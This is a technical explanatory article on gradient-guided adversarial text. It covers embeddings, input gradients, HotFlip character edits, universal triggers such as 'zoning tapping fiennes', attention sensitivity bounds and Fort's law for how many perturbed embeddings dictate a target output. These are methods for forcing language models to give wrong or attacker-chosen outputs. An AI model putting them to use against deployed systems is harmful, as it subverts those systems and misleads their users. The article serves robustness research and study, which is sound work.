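# Gradient-guided adversarial text and the fragility of language model outputs

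## Tokens, embeddings, gradients and adversarial inputs

Gradient-guided adversarial text is text that a computer search assembles to make a language model give a wrong output, or one that the searcher chose beforehand. The search follows the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's error would respond to small changes in the input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used such a search on a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The search found the words "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding them to the start of positive reviews reduced the program's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Such results expose weak points in a system and help researchers work out which patterns in the text a model relies on.

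### From a sentence to a loss

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a news sentence reporting that the South African township of Soweto "marks its 100th birthday on Tuesday in a mood of optimism". A classifier with four possible labels (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech) labelled it World with a probability of 57%.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are units (words, parts of words or symbols) that the model handles as single items from a fixed vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) compares fourteen tokenizers whose vocabularies range from 259 entries, enough for single bytes and little else, to more than 256,000. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Frequent words therefore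 end up as one token and rare words as several. With a large vocabulary, "mood" is probably one token, while "Soweto" may take two or three. The HotFlip classifier uses single characters as tokens, so "mood" becomes four tokens.

Each token has a whole number as its index. The number itself means nothing, since token 4,000 is not twice token 2,000, so the usual mathematical description replaces it with a one-hot vector: all zeros and a single one, in the position of the index. Take a toy vocabulary of five tokens, "in", "a", "mood", "of" and "optimism". The one-hot vector for "mood" is

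o = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

The model also has an embedding matrix E, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose its third row is (0.2, −0.5, 0.9). Multiplying o by E zeroes out every other row, so oE = (0.2, −0.5, 0.9). This vector is the embedding of "mood", the numbers that represent the token at the model's input. In practice, software looks up the row directly, which gives the same result.

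Real embeddings are much longer. According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and uses 16,384 numbers per embedding. Its embedding matrix therefore contains about 2.1 billion numbers. The model also needs to represent word order. In the simplest design, it adds to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

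The network's layers then turn the embeddings into scores, called logits. A classifier produces one score per label, while a language model produces one for every token in its vocabulary, each a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 2.0 for World, 1.1 for Sci/Tech, 0.5 for Business and −0.1 for Sports (invented here to match the 57%) become 57%, 23%, 13% and 7%.

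The loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits a given answer. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer. For the Soweto sentence and the label World, the loss is −ln 0.57, or about 0.56. Ebrahimi and colleagues then changed one letter, "mood" to "mooP", and the classifier switched to Sci/Tech with 95% probability. That left at most 5% for World, so the loss rose to at least −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. For a language model, the answer is usually several tokens, such as the rest of an encyclopedia sentence, and the loss is the average of the losses on those tokens.

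### The gradient with respect to the input

Training also uses gradients. A training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and then adjusts the weights. An adversarial search keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each number in the input, and adjusts the input instead.

Let x be the embeddings of the whole sentence, laid end to end, and L(x) the loss. For each entry xᵢ, the gradient g has an entry gᵢ = ∂L/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the loss changes with xᵢ. If gᵢ is 2, raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02, and if gᵢ is −2, the same increase lowers the loss by about 0.02. For a sixteen-token input to Llama 3.1 405B, the gradient has 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 entries.

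Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes training feasible, computes all of them in one backward sweep through the network. The sweep begins at the scores. With softmax and a logarithmic loss, the rate for each label's score equals the label's probability, minus 1 if the label is correct. In the Soweto example, the rates are −0.43 for World, +0.23 for Sci/Tech, +0.13 for Business and +0.07 for Sports. A slightly higher World score would therefore lower the loss, and a slightly higher score for any other label would raise it. The sweep then uses the chain rule of calculus to combine these rates with those of each lower layer in turn, until it reaches the embeddings.

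A derivative describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change, but tokens are discrete, and no vocabulary has an entry one hundredth of the way from "mood" to "food". In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore changed the embeddings instead of the words. Everything after the embedding lookup is arithmetic on real numbers. Layers that accept (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) also accept (0.21, −0.5, 0.9), even if no token has that embedding, so the loss has a gradient there (except at isolated kinks, which cause little trouble in practice). A vector added to the embeddings in this way is called an embedding perturbation. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge that the changed embedding corresponds to no word, so nobody could type it.

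Ebrahimi and colleagues take the derivative a step further back, with respect to the one-hot vectors, by treating the zeros and ones as real numbers. Since the embedding at a given position is oE, the chain rule gives the entry for token k as the dot product eₖ · g, where eₖ is the embedding of token k and g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. A single backward pass therefore gives a number for every token in the vocabulary, including those not in the sentence. Searches for real words start from these numbers.

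### Adversarial inputs and access to the model

An adversarial input is one that someone has searched for to make the model give a chosen or wrong output. An older, narrower definition is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a natural-looking input x̃ that is very close to a real example x (‖x − x̃‖ is tiny) but receives a wrong label. Text requires the wider definition because a search may add words instead of slightly changing existing ones, as with the three words in front of the film reviews.

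The search can be targeted or untargeted. A targeted search tries to produce an output chosen in advance by lowering the loss for that output. An untargeted search accepts any wrong output and raises the loss for the correct one. The original formulation, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), is targeted. It takes an image x and a label l and seeks the shortest vector r such that the classifier assigns x + r to l, while every pixel stays within its valid range. One of the paper's figures shows a set of quite different pictures, all slightly altered, all of which the network classified as ostriches. The "mooP" edit came from an untargeted search, so the Sci/Tech label was not chosen in advance. When the same method changed "opposition" to "oBposition" in a story about British politics, the label went from World to Business.

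The methods available for finding adversarial inputs depend on the searcher's access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Computing a gradient requires only the architecture and weights, and a developer who publishes a model's weights gives both to anyone who downloads them. In a black-box setting, the searcher can only submit inputs and read outputs. NIST separates score-based attacks, in which the searcher receives the model's probabilities or logits, from decision-based ones, in which the searcher receives only the final label. With scores, the searcher can roughly approximate the gradient by changing the input a little, querying the model again and noting the difference. The searcher can also use transfer, which means finding an input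 with the gradients of a different, open model and trying it on the closed one. White-box results are therefore the natural measure of a worst case, though they may overstate what an outsider could do to a model behind a commercial interface.

By 2004 researchers had shown that small changes to an e-mail could defeat linear spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found the same problem in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" for images with changes too slight to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that a single step along the signs of the gradient is often enough to create such images, which made them quick to compute. Miyato and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2016 by perturbing embeddings, and in 2017 HotFlip edited the characters themselves. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues optimized sequences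 of tokens that have their intended effect when placed before almost any input, both for classifiers and for GPT-2. Tao, Friedland and Kong recount in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) that by 2023 researchers were applying adversarial methods to the safety training of large language models.

### Three meanings of "small"

For images, the size of the change to each pixel is nearly enough to judge whether an alteration matters. Digital pictures typically store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than that. A viewer won't notice them, and they don't alter what the picture shows.

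A change to text can be called "small" because it moves the text a short distance in embedding space, usually measured by the length of the perturbation vector, because it alters only a few characters or tokens, or because a human reader would understand the text as before. A change that is small in one sense is often not small in another, so a claim that a small change flipped a model's output is hard to judge without knowing which sense the author meant.

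Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that inserting "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, and that a model which then changes its label has made no mistake. They therefore hold adversarial text to a stricter standard than adversarial images: it should read fluently and still deserve its original label. When they had crowd workers rate reviews altered by three attack methods, every method had sacrificed some of the original sentiment to fool the classifier. Some of the apparent fragility in such results is therefore the classifier responding correctly to a change in meaning.

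Replacing a word with one whose embedding is close may not preserve the meaning either. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, the third-nearest neighbour of "good" is "bad", at a cosine distance of 0.361 (0 means the vectors point the same way, and 1 means they are at right angles). The researchers attribute this to the two words modifying the same nouns. Learning embeddings by predicting text therefore tends to place the words close together, even though their meanings are opposite.

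Character edits go wrong in the opposite direction, with little change for the reader and a large one for the vector. The HotFlip classifier builds the vector for each word out of its characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues took several words, made one edit to each, and listed the words whose vectors then lay nearest:

| Original word | After one edit | Nearest words to the edited form |
|---|---|---|
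| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

A person who sees "loral news" in a sentence will read it as "local news", but the classifier's vector for the word has moved close to "moral". Ebrahimi and colleagues picked words for which the original had dropped out of the five nearest neighbours, so their table is evidence that one edit can have this effect, but not of how often it does. Their data on human readers are better. They showed people 600 news items, half of them with edits that had fooled the classifier, and median accuracy at naming the topic was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the edited ones.

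Most current language models work with pieces of words, and in these models the same kind of jump has a different cause. When one character changes, the word may no longer match its familiar token, so the tokenizer splits it into several unrelated pieces, each with its own embedding. Tao and colleagues measured this effect with random noise and found that, at the same rate of corruption, replacing characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words. "Few edits" is therefore ambiguous, since one edited character can amount to several edited tokens. Token disturbance also doesn't fully account for how much the model's representation shifts. For the same amount of disturbance, removing a content word shifted the representation more than respelling one.

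Evidence is mixed on whether models are more robust when they read single characters or bytes, which cannot be split any further. Ebrahimi and colleagues argued that character-level models are especially easy to mislead because they produce a vector for every possible string, which fills the space with near neighbours. Altıntaş and colleagues, however, trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, and found the byte-level one substantially more robust than the standard kind to the misspellings and odd formatting that people produce. The most likely explanation is that HotFlip edits come from a search for the worst case, unlike everyday typing errors.

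## Why a small change to the embeddings can change the output

An embedding perturbation changes a model's output when it makes another output score higher than the one the model had chosen. Whether a small perturbation can do this depends on the original gap between the two scores and how quickly the perturbation closes it. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of why the gap can close so quickly. The perturbation changes every input number by a tiny amount in the direction that narrows the gap, and the tiny effects add up. Their argument was about images, but the same arithmetic applies to embeddings.

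### The margin and the first-order estimate

The margin is the chosen output's score minus the runner-up's. In the Soweto example, World scored 2.0 and Sci/Tech scored 1.1, so the margin was 0.9. We write World's score minus Sci/Tech's as F(x), where x is again the embeddings of the whole input laid end to end. The label changes once F(x) falls below zero, because Sci/Tech then scores higher than World.

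Let g now be the gradient of F instead of the gradient of the loss. For a short perturbation δ,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = |g| |δ| cos θ.

Here |g| and |δ| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. The term g·δ is the first-order estimate of the change in the margin. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so a perturbation of fixed length reduces the margin most when it points directly opposite to g. The margin then falls by about |g| |δ| and reaches zero when the perturbation's length is about F(x)/|g|.

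The loss is less suitable for this calculation because it flattens out as the model becomes more confident. With only two possible outputs, the loss on the chosen one is ln(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the score difference, and its slope with respect to F is −1/(1 + e^F). That slope is −0.12 when F is 2 and −0.00005 when F is 10. A confident model can therefore have a loss gradient close to zero even though its scores still respond just as strongly to the input. Another advantage of the score difference is that the answer always changes at zero.

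### Aligned steps and random steps

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear model, whose score is the dot product w·x of a weight vector w and the input x. If each input number can change by at most ε, the score rises most when every number with a positive weight increases by ε and every number with a negative weight decreases by ε. For an input of n numbers and weights with average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. Doubling n therefore doubles the rise, even though no number changes by more than ε. A neural network is not linear, but for small enough changes its gradient can be used in place of w.

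Suppose an input has 20 tokens with 768 numbers per embedding, or 15,360 coordinates in total. Suppose also that every component of the gradient has a size of 0.05, every coordinate moves by 0.01, and the margin is 2. Each coordinate then changes the score difference by 0.0005. If all the changes have the same sign, they add up to 15,360 × 0.0005 = 7.68, nearly four times the margin.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each move instead, each coordinate contributes +0.0005 or −0.0005 with equal probability, so the expected total is zero. The standard deviation is 0.0005 × √15,360, or about 0.06, and closing the margin would take a result 32 standard deviations from the mean. Both perturbations have length 1.24 and differ only in their angle to the gradient. The aligned perturbation has a cosine of −1 with the gradient, while the random one typically has a cosine of magnitude about 1/124.

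| Tokens perturbed | Coordinates | Aligned change in the margin | Standard deviation of a random change | Move per coordinate that would close a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15,360 | 7.68 | 0.06 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 768 | 0.38 | 0.014 | 0.052 |

Applying the same step to only one token reduces the margin from 2 to 1.62, so the answer doesn't change. Each coordinate would have to move about five times as far to change it.

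The example assumes that the gradient is spread evenly across the coordinates. If a gradient of the same length were concentrated in 100 coordinates, each component would be about 0.62, and moving every coordinate by 0.01 would change the score difference by only 0.62. A search limited only by total length could still change it by 7.68 by using the whole length of 1.24 on those 100 coordinates. A limit on each coordinate and a limit on total length can therefore lead to very different conclusions about the same model. The example doesn't show how many sensitive directions a trained network has, or why.

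For a linear classifier, the estimate is exact. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the perturbation that changes the score w·x to −w·x: every coordinate moves by 2|w·x| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The textbook concludes that small adversarial perturbations are possible when the score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector. This condition depends on the ratio of the two, so either a small score (the margin) or a large weight vector (the gradient) can satisfy it.

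Goodfellow and colleagues tested the exact case on a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People could still read the digits easily, because the pictures are almost purely black and white. The same step gave a deep network for all ten digits an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For GoogLeNet, a large network that classifies photographs, they show an example in which a step of 0.007 was enough to change the answer.

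As a control, they also trained the digit network on images with random noise added, raising or lowering each pixel by ε. It still misclassified 86.2% of the gradient-based images, hardly better than the network trained without noise. Such noise almost never aligns with a harmful direction, so training on it does little to protect the network against steps that do. All these error rates were measured on images, so they do not carry over to text as the arithmetic does.

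### What attention adds

The calculation takes the size of the gradient as given. In a language model, that size depends largely on attention, the operation a transformer uses to move information between tokens. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives an attention score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values.

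A perturbation can change both the values in an attention layer and the weights used to average them. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) treats these effects separately, holding one fixed while the other changes. When only the values change, the averaging cannot amplify the perturbation, because a weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. When only the weights change, the layer multiplies the perturbation by the vectors of other tokens, so the effect grows with the size of those vectors.

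A function is Lipschitz if there is some number K such that changing the input by any distance changes the output by at most K times that distance. The smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard dot-product attention has no such K, so there is no limit on how large the change in its output can be relative to the change in its input.

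Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the attention score of two tokens is their product. If the tokens are 0, 10 and −10, the first token's scores are all zero, so each weight is 1/3 and the token's output is the average, 0. Raising the first token to 0.01 changes its scores with the other two to 0.1 and −0.1, and their weights to about 0.37 and 0.30. The output rises to 0.67, 67 times the change in the input. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the same change raises the output to about 57.5. The rate of change at zero is essentially the variance of the tokens, and since tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, no constant K bounds it for every input. Kim and colleagues proved the same for full attention layers with many heads (parallel copies of the operation, each with its own matrices), and found that the result still holds with bias terms.

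The proof depends on inputs of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues point out that a limit on the inputs makes attention Lipschitz again, with a constant that depends on the limit. Transformers have such a limit in practice. As Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, explain, normalization layers rescale each token before it reaches attention, so that its length cannot exceed some R fixed by the model's parameters. For n tokens of length at most R, they prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most

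√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)^½,

where V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and the double bars stand for the most a matrix can stretch a vector. For a fixed R this grows with the square root of n. Once the inputs are large, it also grows with the square of R, so doubling their size can quadruple the bound. A bound in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), for inputs whose entries all lie between −A and A, likewise grows with the square of A.

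Castin and colleagues then measured how sensitive attention is on real text. They split *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news stories into passages of 2 to 100 tokens and ran them through BERT and GPT-2. For each passage, they computed the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the attention layer stretches a very small perturbation of that input. In BERT, the constant grew roughly with the fourth root of the passage length, so going from 25 to 100 tokens would raise it by about 40%, compared with a doubling in the worst case. To reach the worst case, they had to construct artificial inputs in which all tokens but one are identical. A long input also need not be sensitive. If a passage repeats one vector n times and V is the identity matrix, the constant is 1 for every n.

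The trained version of GPT-2 did not fit this pattern, because its constant sometimes grew faster than the square root of the length. Castin and colleagues attribute this to longer passages having larger token vectors after normalization, so that n and R rose together.

Normalization limits the size of what enters attention, but it can enlarge a perturbation. LayerNorm, the most common kind, subtracts the mean of a token's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. Emadi shows that this multiplies a perturbation by at most the largest scale parameter divided by the standard deviation. With a scale of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a change of 0.01 can become 0.5. Adding the same amount to all of a token's numbers has no effect, because it only shifts the mean, which LayerNorm subtracts.

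Software adds a small constant under the square root in the normalization layer so that it never divides by zero. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026) proves that, with this constant, the sensitivity of an entire transformer stays below a bound that depends only on its weights and architecture. The bound may be enormous, but it is finite, so the theorem of Kim and colleagues applies to attention without normalization rather than to a complete network of this kind.

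### Local bounds, and why a large bound proves little

The bound of Castin and colleagues covers every input up to a given size, so it must hold even for the worst possible attention weights. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for one particular input, using the weights the model computes for it. One factor in this bound measures how strongly the softmax reacts to a change in the scores. The factor is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. This limit is highest, at 0.5, when two tokens share the attention equally. It is about 0.04 when one token has a weight of 0.98 and another has 0.02, and 0.01 when a hundred tokens have equal weights. Attention should therefore be most sensitive when it is divided evenly between two tokens. On a vision transformer, Yudin and colleagues' estimate of the softmax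 factor was off by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for an earlier formula. They did not test language models.

Emadi reaches a different conclusion about the hundred equal weights by calculating exactly how much weight can move in total when no attention score changes by more than a given amount. The calculation divides the tokens into two groups whose total weights are as close to one half as possible. If p is the weight of one group, the sensitivity is 4p(1 − p) divided by the softmax temperature, which is normally 1. A hundred equal weights divide evenly into two groups, so their sensitivity is 1, the maximum. If a single token has 98% of the weight, the sensitivity is about 0.08.

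The two results differ only in how they measure distance. If a hundred weights are equal, and half of the scores rise by 0.1 while the other half fall by 0.1, each weight changes by about 0.001, and these changes add up to 0.1. Emadi divides this total by the largest change to any one score, also 0.1, which gives a ratio of 1. Yudin and colleagues use Euclidean length, by which the changes in score have length 1 and the changes in weight have length 0.01, so the ratio is 0.01. Emadi's measure better suits a perturbation that may move every token a little, as in the calculation with 15,360 coordinates.

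It also explains why Emadi's bound for a whole attention layer does not grow with the length of the input. The bound concerns the single most affected token. Converting it into a bound on all tokens together can multiply it by up to the square root of the length, so it does not conflict with Castin and colleagues' result.

Attention can remain highly sensitive during training even as it concentrates on fewer tokens. Emadi followed three GPT-2-style models of 774 million parameters through their first 2,000 training updates. The average weight on the most attended token rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but at every checkpoint and in every layer sampled, at least half of the attention distributions stayed within 0.5% of maximal sensitivity. Sensitivity fell only in a minority of cases, where one token received most of the weight. The runs were too short to show what happens in a fully trained model.

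Bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a whole network usually come from multiplying the constants of its layers. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the rule that the constant of two functions in sequence is at most the product of their constants. The product can be far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave every input unchanged. Their true constant is 1, but the product is 100. For twelve such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is 10²⁴.

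In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights of transformers during training so that they could compute a Lipschitz bound for each finished model. A model with 145 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 39.5% of the time, as good as an ordinary model of its kind, but its bound was 10²⁶⁴. The model stayed far below this bound in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. When they forced the bound down to 10, accuracy dropped to 21.2%.

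An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can show that a model is robust to small perturbations, but it can't show that a model is fragile. If the score difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most K and the margin is F, then no perturbation shorter than F/K can change the answer. With a margin of 2 and K = 10, that length is 0.2. With K = 10²⁶⁴, it is practically zero, which is compatible with either a fragile model or a robust one. Evidence of fragility has to come from a perturbation that changes the answer or from a measured gradient. Luo and colleagues note that, on a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient length anywhere in the domain, so the constant is at least as large as any measured gradient length.

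A smaller bound seems to go with more robustness. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple image classifiers with the same 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. It took larger perturbations to make the one with the smaller bound fail. The two were also trained with different algorithms, so the bound may not fully explain the difference.

### Where the first-order estimate fails

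The estimate treats a curved function as a straight line, so its error grows with the length of the step. In the example with 15,360 coordinates, the margin starts at 2 and the gradient has a length of 6.2, so the estimate predicts that the answer will change at a distance of 2/6.2, or about 0.32. Suppose the true margin at distance t is 2 − 6.2t + 15t². The margin first falls at the predicted rate, but it reaches a minimum of about 1.36 and then rises, so the answer never changes. If the function curved the other way, the answer would change sooner than predicted.

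Attention easily produces this kind of error. With the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the output's rate of change with respect to the first token is about 6,667 at zero, so the first-order estimate of the output is 333 when that token is raised to 0.05. The true output is about 99, because nearly all the weight is then on the token 100 and an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged.

By 2016 the linear explanation was generally accepted, according to *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested its premise in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many image networks consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm finds every kink along a straight line through the input space. They found that the networks bend more along the direction of the gradient's signs than along random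 directions, and concluded that the explanation's core assumption was false. This is good evidence that networks are not unusually straight in harmful directions. But Goodfellow and colleagues' single steps still worked, and a line with many slight kinks can still be close to straight. The gradient can reliably show which direction is harmful even when it poorly predicts the size of a step's effect.

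**Saturation.** When a softmax puts nearly all its weight on one item, small changes to its inputs barely affect it, and its gradient is close to zero. Using scores instead of the loss avoids this problem at the model's output, but every attention layer has its own softmax. Suppose an attention softmax divides its weight between two tokens, and one token's score is 10 points higher. The derivative of that token's weight with respect to its lead is about 0.00005, so a first-order estimate predicts almost no shift. But reducing the lead by 20 points would give the other token almost all the attention, so in this case the estimate makes the model look safer than it is.

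A margin protects the answer when it is large compared with the gradient, at least as far as the linear approximation holds. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 raises a margin of 2 to 20, but it also makes the gradient ten times as large, so the distance to a change of answer stays the same. Newhouse and colleagues cite the same point in reverse, noting that dividing the scores by K turns any classifier with a constant of K into one with a constant of 1 without changing its answers. Confidence on its own is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Margins also vary along a text. When a language model is choosing between two near-synonyms, its margin may be close to zero, and almost any perturbation will change the choice. That may not matter to the reader, but the chosen word becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards.

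**The scale of the embeddings.** Whether a step of 0.01 is small depends on the size of the embedding's coordinates. Castin and colleagues found that the token vectors entering BERT's first attention layer had an average length of about 15.5. Changing all 768 coordinates of such a vector by 0.01 moves it by 0.28, less than 2% of its length. In a model whose embedding coordinates were typically around 0.02, the same step would be half the embedding's length. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the weights that multiply them by ten would leave the model's behavior unchanged, but a perturbation would have to be ten times as long to change its answer.

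When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of networks whose internal values had no upper limit, the networks learned during training to make those values very large, so the perturbation became small by comparison. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalized their word embeddings before perturbing them. A radius ε is only informative when compared with the typical length of an embedding or the distance from one token to its nearest neighbour. Rewording a prompt also changes its embeddings by some δ, whose length should be judged by the same comparisons, but this δ is usually far too long for a first-order estimate to be reliable.

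## Why networks have such sensitive directions

The first-order argument does not explain why training produces networks with large gradients, or why the harmful directions look meaningless to people. One explanation is that an attacker controls far more input numbers than are needed to determine the output. Another is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another. A third is that networks learn patterns in the training data that predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Most of the evidence comes from work on images, and only the first explanation comes with attacks on language models.

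### Dimension mismatch

A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, and a classifier assigns it to one of ten classes. Fort (2023) argues in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* that this imbalance is a key reason image classifiers are easy to mislead. When there are many dimensions and few classes, the regions for different classes commonly border one another, so a region with the wrong label is usually close by. With a language model, an experimenter can vary both sides of the imbalance by choosing how many embeddings to perturb and how long an output to demand. For a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵗ possible outputs of t tokens.

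Fort tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each trial used random tokens as the context and random tokens as the target. Fort added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first a tokens and used Adam, a common gradient-based optimizer, to lower the loss on the target for up to 300 steps. A trial succeeded if the model, always picking its highest-scoring token, then produced the target exactly. The target length at which half the trials succeeded, t_max, roughly followed the law

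t_max = κfa/n.

Here f is the fraction of each embedding's coordinates that the perturbation may change, n is the number of context-target pairs that one perturbation must work for at once, and κ is a constant for each model. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 128. Perturbing eight embeddings could therefore control about 1,000 output tokens, and perturbing half the coordinates of one embedding could control about 64.

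To compare models, Fort counts bits. An embedding of d numbers with p bits each has dp bits, and choosing one output token takes log₂ V bits. If the searcher needs χ input bits for every output bit, then

κ = dp/(χ log₂ V).

The smallest Pythia model has d = 512, p = 16, a vocabulary of about 50,000 and a κ of about 24. Its embeddings have 8,192 bits each and an output token takes 15.6, so χ = 8,192/(24 × 15.6), or about 22. A simpler ratio, d/κ, gives the number of embedding coordinates needed per output token, here about 21. The two are nearly equal because χ is d/κ multiplied by p/log₂ V, and 16/15.6 is close to 1. Fort gives a range of 16 to 25 for χ in one place and for d/κ in another. The measurements roughly support both readings, but only for the Pythia models:

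| Model | d | κ | d/κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 28.9 |

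Fort calls χ surprisingly constant, given how much the models differ in size. But three of the models have embeddings of the same width, 2,048, and their κ ranges from 43 to 128. Something besides width, perhaps the training data, must change κ by a factor of three.

Fort also replaced actual tokens in the 70-million-parameter model. The search went through the first *a* tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, tried the whole vocabulary at each position and kept the best token. Controlling one output token took about 8 replaced input tokens on average, compared with about 1/24 of one token's embedding when embeddings were perturbed. A token carries only 15.6 bits and an embedding 8,192, so if effect were proportional to bits, a replaced token would have about 0.002 times the effect of a perturbed embedding. The measured ratio was 0.005, which makes replacing tokens 2.6 times as effective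 per bit. Fort attributes this to the model having been trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. A search that revisited earlier positions might have needed fewer tokens, so 8 is probably an overestimate.

The most serious objection is that Fort did not limit the size of the perturbations, and names size-limited ones as future work. Adam ran at a learning rate of 0.1, which lets a coordinate move by roughly 0.1 per step, or as much as 30 over 300 steps, whereas the coordinates of BERT's token vectors are typically about 0.56. The experiments measure how much of the output a searcher can dictate by choosing an embedding freely, and a searcher could have that much control even over a model that is not sensitive to small steps. Some of the law also follows from counting. A perturbation with B bits of freedom can select at most 2^B different outputs, so the length of the longest target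 that a searcher can reliably dictate has an upper limit proportional to a. The experiments show that gradient descent reaches about a twentieth of that limit in most of the models. They don't show that an input producing the wrong output lies near the original input, which was the original claim about images.

### Superposition

In interpretability research, a "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as being written in French. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of the network's internal vectors. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if a network has more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the link between superposition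 and adversarial inputs to a 2022 study of small artificial networks by Elhage and colleagues. Overlap does little harm when few features are active at once, but someone searching for an adversarial input can activate many features slightly. If fifty features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading of the target by 0.25.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best perturbation for a simple network. It multiplies the input x by a matrix W to get a shorter vector h = Wx, and the score of class c is the dot product u_c·h. A perturbation δ raises the score of class k relative to class j by

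(u_k − u_j)·Wδ = δ·Wᵀ(u_k − u_j).

The gradient of the score difference is therefore Wᵀ(u_k − u_j), and the best perturbation of length ε points along it:

δ = ε Wᵀ(u_k − u_j) / |Wᵀ(u_k − u_j)|.

The i-th entry is proportional to the overlap between the direction of input i and u_k − u_j. An input unrelated to either class therefore also changes if its direction overlaps with u_k − u_j.

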